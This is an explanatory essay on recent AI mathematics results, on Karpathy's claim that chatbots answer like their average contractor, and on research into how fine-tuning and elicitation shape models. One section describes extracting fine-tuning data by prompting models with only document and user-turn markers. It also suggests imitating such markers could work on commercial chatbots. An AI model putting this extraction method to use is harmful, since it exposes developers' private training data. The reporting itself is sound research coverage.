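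Specialists who examined the August results found that they combined known ideas in new ways. One result shows that at least one group, a kind of algebraic structure, can't be approximated by simpler ones in a certain way. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Another result, on packing balls in spaces of many dimensions, depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The manuscript presented that argument as original. A theorem can be new even when an essential part of its proof is borrowed, and a search for matching text wouldn't detect the borrowing.

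OpenAI chose which results to publish, so we can't use them to work out how often a model succeeds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a success rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom which open problems he considered most difficult and significant, and turned his selection into 68 conjectures. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per problem, $300 of computing and no internet access, though it could consult an offline library of mathematics papers.

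GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which brought its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
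| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. Having to write the proof in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. A Lean version of the May disproof took 1.2 million lines, compared with 18 pages in English, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the English version could cite.

### The October manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

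On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Checking has been slow, with mixed results. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read thirty in his own field and thought seven were relevant, one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

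By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. People or models had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

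The manuscript that experts have studied most closely proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had expected even the weaker version to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) explains that it didn't. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

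On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified it as correct, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though no one yet fully understands it.

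Claude's work with Levent Alpöge on the Riemann Hypothesis is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, because Alpöge, a specialist, was directing it. Zvi quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He says the argument descends from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and he thinks one of Claude's steps will astonish his colleagues. If he is right, that step may be harder to call a recombination of known methods than anything in the August results, but other mathematicians have yet to work through it.

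### What an original proof rules out

If nobody had solved Bloom's problems, Astra can't have copied its solutions from its training data. As the 2025 episode showed, a forgotten paper can contain the answer to a supposedly open problem. That is less likely here because Bloom chose problems that matter to many specialists, and no one knew of a solution to any of them in August 2026. No model that Epoch AI had tested by the end of October had training data from later than June.

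If a proof passes Lean's checks, readers also can't be merely imagining that it makes sense. It is implausible that the model found a proof by trying random steps until the checker accepted one. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six extra attempts, once for as little as $47, and random search wouldn't succeed so regularly.

Lean can't establish that a result or its ideas are new, and even an original proof may draw on someone else's unpublished work. In September OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on the same problem, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it. The model is private, so outsiders can't repeat the work to check. OpenAI also says that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a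 single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland treats this statement as unverified for the same reason.

The proofs also don't show whether the model learned the methods from published papers or found some of them during reinforcement learning. Success in mathematics may not carry over to questions without a checkable answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could struggle to plan a wedding even when they can solve the hardest mathematical problems.

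## Whether a chatbot answers like its average contractor

### Karpathy's claim

In November 2024, after someone suggested asking an AI how to run a government, Andrej Karpathy argued that people expect too much of the advice and explanations they get from chatbots. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, wrote that language models learn "basically by imitation on data from human labelers", the contractors who write or rate answers. He said people should think of asking an AI as "asking the average data labeler" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2024).

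His example was a question about the top ten sights in Amsterdam. A contractor probably saw a similar question at some point, spent twenty minutes on Google and Tripadvisor, and wrote a list of ten. That list then became the correct answer in training. For a city that no contractor had covered, the model would list similar kinds of places based on what it had learned in pretraining.

Tencent News reprinted the discussion that followed, in which one reader objected that contractors grade answers and don't write out a list for every city. Karpathy replied that they write some of the lists, and that these examples determine what kind of place the model picks for other cities. He still thought the chatbot's instant answer was roughly what the labelling team would send back after an hour. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* quotes a blunter version,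 in which the user might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" $10 for half an hour of research, with Mary also having to follow the company's 100-page manual on how to answer.

Karpathy cautioned that the "average" contractor may be an expert, because companies hire programmers to write answers about code and physicians to write answers about medicine. The mathematician Terence Tao has contributed training data, but a model trained on it won't reach his level if it lacks the underlying knowledge. Karpathy also made an exception for reinforcement learning and qualified the whole claim with "roughly speaking (and today)".

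The claim that a chatbot answers like its average contractor is true only if chatbots learn by imitating contractors' answers. The imitation must also produce something like an average, and the result must be no better than the people imitated.

### How much of the training is imitation

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train the model to predict what somebody else wrote, so "imitation" describes them well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and has no text to imitate. In 2024 Karpathy thought this mattered little outside fields where answers are easy to score, such as mathematics.

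He has since given it much more weight. In December 2025 he described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a major new stage of training, in which models develop strategies that look like reasoning (Willison, 2025). His *2025 LLM Year in Review* attributes most of that year's progress to this stage, which developers ran for much longer on models of about the same size. In April 2026 he wrote that models had improved dramatically at programming partly because software tests either pass or fail, whereas good writing is hard to score (quoted in Willison, 2026). The premise that a chatbot imitates its contractors is therefore weakest for code and mathematics. It is stronger for a list of sights, though ratings also affect those answers.

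Karpathy's description of the people that models imitate also changed. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that developers train models "by imitation of humans and the data that they've put on the Internet". People who write on the internet are a far larger and stranger group than a company's contractors. On 7 December 2025 he recommended thinking of language models as simulators that can produce many viewpoints, according to Blockchain News' *Understanding LLMs as Simulators*.

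### The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes such contractors in unusual detail. The paper is about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, the researchers checked how often each one agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and graded the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts. Nineteen of those hired later filled in an anonymous survey. Most were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

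Under the written instructions, answers were to be helpful, truthful and harmless. For example, they shouldn't ramble or assume that "football" means the American game. The contractors were to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They could use a shared chat room to ask the researchers about difficult cases.

| Training step | Prompts | What contractors supplied |
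|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine model answers to each |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 fine-tuning prompts, and customers submitted the rest. The number of separate pieces of writing was smaller, because the researchers made several training examples from the same instruction by combining it with different sample questions and answers.

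The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for the customers' prompts. The median for the contractors' own prompts was 18 tokens, or about 14 words, much shorter than a researched list of ten sights. At these averages, the demonstrations total about 555,000 tokens, roughly five times the length of the first Harry Potter book.

GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, about 540,000 times as many as the demonstrations contained. The researchers ran the demonstrations through the model 16 times, which lowers the ratio to about 34,000 to 1. Training on the demonstrations took 4.9 units of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining and 60 for the complete InstructGPT recipe.

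This small addition changed the model's behaviour a great deal. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3 of the same size, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

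InstructGPT could also do things that its contractors had hardly demonstrated. Around 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, but the model wrote a French story about a frog that wants to travel to ancient Greece. It could also explain what a piece of code was for, although the data contained very little code. GPT-3 could already do such tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully. The model's knowledge of French and programming must therefore have come mostly from pretraining, and fine-tuning made the model use it when asked.

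Karpathy accepts this division. A reader pointed out that chatbots don't deny the moon landing, even though much of what people write about it does. Karpathy answered that the model retains information about the denials from pretraining, while fine-tuning makes it write like someone who rejects them. On this version of the claim, the contractors define the role the chatbot plays, and most of what it says in that role comes from the internet. This is more plausible than the idea of a stored list, but it also means that a chatbot can draw on facts and languages that none of its contractors know.

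The contractors weren't free to answer as they liked. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the contractors' instructions and settled the difficult cases, and they say InstructGPT was therefore trained on their own preferences as well as the contractors'. OpenAI's customers also influenced it through the prompts they sent. Even with shared instructions, the contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, and they would probably have agreed less often without the instructions.

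To test Karpathy's claim directly, researchers would give a chatbot and its contractors the same questions, allow the contractors an hour, and ask other people to compare the answers. Ouyang and colleagues compared models only with other models, so the contractors' preference for InstructGPT doesn't show whether they would have liked their own answers better.

### What a model learns from people who disagree

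Stafford-Fraser, a computer scientist, reposted Karpathy's claim under the title *Wisdom of the crowds, or lowest common denominator?* The answer depends on what "average" means, because lists of sights can't be averaged the way numbers can. If half the contractors start their lists with the Rijksmuseum and half with the Anne Frank House, no list is halfway between the two.

As in pretraining, the model learns how probable each answer is. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, those probabilities would be

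$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i(x)\,p_i(y \mid x)$$

where $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that contractor $i$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $g_i(x)$ is the share of the answers to that prompt that contractor $i$ writes. Each of the two openings would get a probability of 0.5.

Karpathy described the same behaviour in the discussion of his post. A reader imagined that 100 contractors say a "Gropy" is blue and 100 say it is yellow. Karpathy agreed that the model would answer blue half the time and yellow the other half. It would hardly ever reply that people disagree, because no contractor had written that. Another reader objected that chatbots describe almost every debated question as debated. Karpathy attributed this to the instructions, which tell contractors to stay neutral on such questions. If so, the neutral answer also imitates what contractors wrote.

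The prompt changes which answers are probable. A request for Amsterdam's sights "for an architecture student" makes the wording and choices of people who write about architecture more likely. Anthropic's persona selection model is based on a similar idea. In this account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. Post-training doesn't produce an average of all those characters, which would be useless as an assistant.

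Karpathy is still right about the average in one sense. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that if every contractor writes the same share of the answers and the model draws each answer according to the learned probabilities, the model's expected score is the mean of the contractors' scores. It therefore can't exceed the best contractor's score.

### Why the most common answer can beat the average contractor

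Most chatbots don't draw answers in exactly this way, because they use a low sampling temperature, which favours the most likely answers. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Zhang and colleagues point out that a low temperature works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each contractor independently gets it right 60% of the time. If 11 contractors answer, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 contractors this rises to about 98%, and with 1,001 the majority is wrong about once in ten billion cases. If a question has more than two possible answers and the contractors who get it wrong split among the wrong ones, the right answer needs fewer votes to come first.

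A model trained on answers from many such contractors gives the right answer a probability of about 0.6. The table shows how temperature changes that probability, assuming each answer is a single token. The last column is for a question to which 60% of the contractors give the same wrong answer.

| Temperature | Right answer, 60% of contractors right | Right answer, 60% share an error |
|---|---|---|
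| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

For example, the Dutch government sits in The Hague, but 60% of contractors might say Amsterdam, because it is the capital. Hiring a thousand more people with the same belief wouldn't correct the mistake, and lowering the temperature would make the model repeat it more reliably.

InstructGPT's excessive hedging is probably a fault of this kind. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedges partly because they told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. All the contractors worked from the same instructions, so their judgements would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

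### A chess model that outplays its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the voting argument with chess, where a player's strength is easy to measure. They trained separate models on games that people rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 had played on the website Lichess. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to predict the text of a game, one character at a time. Nobody gave the models the rules or showed them the board, and the data didn't include the players' ratings.

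The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. At higher temperatures, their advantage over those players disappeared.

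Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the voting explanation. A weak player makes reasonable moves for most of a game and then blunders. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a critical position is often a good one.

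The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues think its training data lacked diversity, because stronger players choose more similar moves. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The explanation is reasonable, but it is based on only three models, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occur often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

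Chess is an easier case than conversation because each position has a limited number of legal moves and a program can judge them. But Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They stress that their results show errors cancelling out and are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts couldn't.

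### Specialists and combined knowledge

Voting fails when most people are wrong, but the model can still do well if the people who know a subject write more about it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. Suppose a tour guide and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions about museums and Dutch law, each would score 70%. If each of them writes 90% of the training answers in their own field, a model that samples from the learned probabilities scores

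$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%$$

even at temperature 1. It beats both of them because the subject of the question tells it whose answers to expect. Karpathy's remark about physicians and programmers describes the same arrangement.

Abreu and colleagues tested both ideas on invented facts, which couldn't have been in the model's earlier training data. They created simulated experts who each believed a mixture of true and false statements about fictional people and places, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs written from those beliefs. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model got more than 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

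The errors were random by design, which made the model's task easier. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. In another experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about the areas they knew. The model again became highly accurate if there were enough experts and they kept closely enough to their own areas.

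A model may also combine what different people know. If one contractor knows which architect designed a museum and another knows where that architect was born, the model might be able to say where the museum's architect was born, even though neither contractor could. Abreu and colleagues treat this as a third way to outperform every source, since the right answer need not appear anywhere in the training data.

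Karpathy conceded part of this in his replies. He wrote that a chatbot benefits from the wisdom of crowds and performs at the level of an "ensemble" of people. He thought that with human ratings it could in principle give answers that a panel of the ten best experts would choose over any others, which would be far better than the average contractor's. The recent proofs of Erdős's open problems can't be the result of a vote among contractors, because none of them had a correct proof to vote for.

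### Near copies of fine-tuning examples

The strongest evidence that chatbots closely imitate their post-training data comes from an experiment in which Barbero and colleagues gave the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 chatbot only the markers that open a document and a user's turn. The model then generated a user's question and an answer to it. The researchers did this a million times and searched the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each result.

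The researchers compared the texts by meaning as well as by spelling. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical lists have a similarity score of 1. After reading examples at different scores, the researchers decided to count a text as memorised at 0.95 or above.

One text generated by OLMo 2 asks for the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$ and gives five options. A fine-tuning example asks the same question, with the same correct option, 5184, and nearly the same working, but four different wrong options. The two texts have a similarity score of 0.986 when compared by meaning but only 0.699 when compared by the number of changed characters, far below the usual threshold of 0.9. By character matching, the model seemed to have reproduced almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such methods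 miss at least nine-tenths of the matches found by comparing meaning.

That estimate depends on how similar the output must be to a training example to count as memorised. A model that had learned to write arithmetic questions of this type might closely match one of 939,000 examples without having stored it. The researchers mainly compared two prompts. The closest match scored 0.857 on average when the prompt contained only the marker for the start of a document, and 0.892 when the marker for a user's turn was added, so the second marker moves the output towards the fine-tuning data. To separate stored examples from familiar types of question, the researchers would also need to compare the output with similar examples that the model had not trained on. In the arithmetic example, storage is the likelier explanation because the question is identical and the working is nearly identical.

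The model was more likely to reproduce examples that resembled text from earlier training stages, and problems that occurred in several versions. Taken together, its texts covered enough of the original data to replace it in training. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 of the filtered texts. On most tests, this model did about as well as one trained on the original examples. For instance, it scored 78% against 74% on school mathematics problems. It was clearly worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50% against 66%.

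The researchers also recovered reinforcement-learning data. They gave a similar opening to Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. Among 100,000 outputs, they found training questions reproduced word for word, including one that asks for the quotient of two polynomials. The model followed this question with its own reasoning and the correct result.

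Reinforcement learning rewards the answer and never directly trains the model to predict the question. Surprisingly, many of the training questions still became more probable than they were in the base model, some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Barbero and colleagues don't know why.

These findings fit Karpathy's picture, in which an example becomes the model's answer, at least when a user happens to ask a question from the fine-tuning data. They don't show how often that happens, because in the experiment the model wrote the questions as well as the answers. A near copy of a fine-tuning example also may not be a copy of a contractor's work, since models wrote most of the example answers for Olmo 3.

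Chat formatting can also make memorised text harder to extract. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that, for every model and prefix length tested, the prefix test detects much less memorisation when the prefix appears as a user's message. The effect may be smaller for fine-tuning examples because, unlike ordinary training passages, they already have a break between the user's turn and the assistant's.

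Barbero and colleagues tested only open models, where the user controls the markers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic add the markers themselves, so an ordinary user can't ask these companies' chatbots to start writing from the beginning of a user's turn. Earlier research suggests that users might be able to imitate the markers in a message, but Barbero and colleagues did not estimate how much of their post-training data commercial chatbots would reproduce.

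## What a small set of example answers changes in the model

Barbero and colleagues found that a chatbot can reproduce some of its fine-tuning examples almost word for word. Users mostly ask about things the examples don't cover, but a few thousand examples change how a model answers nearly every question. Researchers disagree about whether such examples teach the model anything new or only bring out what it learned in pretraining. They use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to reliably show an ability that the base model already has.

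### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with users. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

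To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's first LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without any preference ratings or reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. They wrote another 200 answers themselves and took the last 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They filtered out Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or mentioned other answers, since an assistant wouldn't write like that. Most of the text therefore came from unpaid website contributors rather than contractors.

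Going by the average lengths, the thousand answers total about 685,000 tokens, more than the roughly 555,000 in InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations. The wikiHow articles make up more than half of the 685,000.

Crowd workers compared the resulting chatbot, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 50% were excellent and 12% were failures. For 20 requests whose format was unlike any of the training examples, 45% of answers were excellent and 20% were failures. These samples are small, but the model could clearly handle kinds of request that were absent from its training examples.

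### Where a chatbot and its base model differ

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how post-training affects individual tokens. They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. For each token, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three.

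Most of the remaining tokens expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the details of its weight and length were mostly the base model's top-ranked tokens. The two models differed less as the answer went on.

Lin and colleagues then gave base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three carefully styled examples, without changing the models' weights. In their tests, base models with this prompt matched or outscored some chat versions, including the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2.

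The token counts support the hypothesis less directly than they seem to. At every step, the base model was given the chat model's answer up to that point, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already leads it towards an answer. Without such an opening, it might repeat the question or make up new ones. Counting tokens also gives "However" the same weight as a digit in a calculation, although one wrong digit can ruin the whole answer. In a 200-token solution to a mathematics problem, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, which is enough to make the difference between a right and a wrong result.

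### Answers without questions

An ordinary fine-tuning example pairs a request with an answer. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues removed the requests from the LIMA examples and trained two base models on the answers alone, so the fine-tuning data never paired a recipe with a request for one. They also trained the models on examples of a single task, such as writing a poem for a given title.

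A language model then compared each model's answers to general requests with those of the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
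| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also reports that models trained only on answers can follow instructions.

This is likely because base models already assign higher probability to answers that fit the request. Hewitt and colleagues gave base models a request and two good answers, one of which belonged to a different request. Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right one 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. For "top ten sights in Amsterdam", a base model probably already gives a list of museums a higher probability than a recipe for tiramisu, but it may give another line of a website's menu a higher probability than either. Training on answers of any kind makes answers more probable, and the model's existing knowledge determines which one it gives.

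The models trained on one task imitated the training examples only in response to similar requests. After training on poems, for example, they still wrote recipes and biographies when asked for them.

The researchers also got a base model to follow instructions by adding three rules they wrote by hand. One slowly raises the probability of ending the text, another penalises repetition, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. The rules contain no facts or examples, but Llama 2 scored 24.4% with them. This is about the same as after training on poems and about half its score after training on answers.

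One objection is that the base models may already have trained on requests with answers, as many newer ones have. Nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama 2, because its training data is private. But OLMo gave similar results, and its developers had not deliberately included any such data.

### What further examples add

LIMA's results against other chatbots, and the scores of the models trained on answers alone, depend on a person or a language model choosing the better of two answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) shows that this method can strongly favor the less accurate model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On new problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers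 to the same problems, using the LIMA researchers' prompt, it chose the first copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the second's only 0.24%. It apparently favored answers that read like a chatbot's, even though most of them were wrong.

They also fine-tuned models from three families on growing numbers of examples. For mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require several steps, the score followed a power law:

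$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, doubling the number of examples would multiply the score by $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15. The pattern held for up to thousands of examples, but it can't continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%.

GPT-4o also sorted the models' wrong answers by type. About 100 examples were enough to remove most formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the number of examples grew to several thousand.

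Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results refute the idea that a few examples bring a model to its best performance, but don't show whether the later examples taught the model to reason or made it use existing skills more reliably. The researchers allow for both possibilities.

Another of their experiments somewhat supports the second reading. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ends, and the base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. A copy fine-tuned on unrelated questions that contained no news got 32% right. Since the fine-tuning couldn't have supplied the answers, it must have improved the model's use of what it already knew or could guess.

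In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to copy ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitations did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, however much of this data they trained on.

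For example, the researchers asked how one learning algorithm improves on another. Like ChatGPT, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. A model trained on a well-informed contractor's answers could likewise pick up their layout and confident tone without learning what the contractor knows.

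This failure fits the part of the hypothesis that knowledge comes from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues attribute it to the weaker base models, and larger base models did improve the results. The one exception was a model fine-tuned on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question. Its accuracy on such questions rose close to ChatGPT's. Examples can therefore greatly improve a specific ability if they concentrate on it.

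### How much information fine-tuning has to add

Part of the disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "style", which nobody had defined precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as

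$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and measured their lengths. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The researchers measured prompts and examples after compressing them with the model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes up very little space.

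Without any program, the three pretrained models tested, which had trained on terabytes of text, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 solved 72.2%. A 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4, on a scale that measures agreement with a reference translation.

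Getting the best possible score takes a much longer program. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on the mathematics problems with 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the mathematics score kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. The model's weights take up about 6 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each, so a program of that size could contain a complete replacement for the model and could hardly be called a superficial addition.

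Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the target score to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A model can be close to a good score but far from its best one, so continued improvement with more examples doesn't refute the hypothesis. This reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program or how high a score has to be, and they found no principled way to choose.

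They also compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on a mathematics test. Afterwards, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. Post-training therefore seems to greatly reduce the extra information the model needs to do well on the test. But Olmo 3's post-training included the test's training examples, which may explain part of the change.

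A program's length measures how much information it contains, not how much computation it does, so a short program can still teach a model a great deal. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules and the learning procedure would fit in a short program, but the network could not play well until it was trained.

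A weaker version of the original claim still holds. For many tasks, pretraining supplies most of the information a model needs to do well, and a small addition can make that information usable. This doesn't mean a few examples are enough for the best performance, or that post-training changes only style.

### Raising a probability and extending the reach

Under a 2026 proposal, training counts as elicitation rather than teaching if the model could already produce the result in a realistic number of attempts. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, for example, about 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one solution, so the solution is already within reach. Training that raises the rate to 60% would therefore count as elicitation, even though the model would seem transformed to a user.

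If the probability is one in a trillion, the same calculation gives about 3 trillion attempts. Nobody can make that many, so training that raises the probability to 60% has extended what the model can do in practice. The practical limit depends on the budget, and a company with a data centre may be able to find a solution that another user can't.

On this view, the type of training matters less than how much it changes the model. Fine-tuning that stays close to the base model mostly changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. New information, tools or a long search can let it give answers it couldn't give before. Whether reinforcement learning does so is a separate dispute.

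### Fine-tuning as the choice of a speaker

The hypothesis describes what changes, but it doesn't explain why examples about Lisbon and slow cookers should also affect answers about Amsterdam. One explanation is that the model treats all these answers as the words of the same speaker. Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing a role in this way in 2023. Marks, Lindsey and Olah developed the idea at Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They suggest asking what sort of character would give a particular answer to a particular prompt, because training on that answer should make the assistant more like that character in every conversation.

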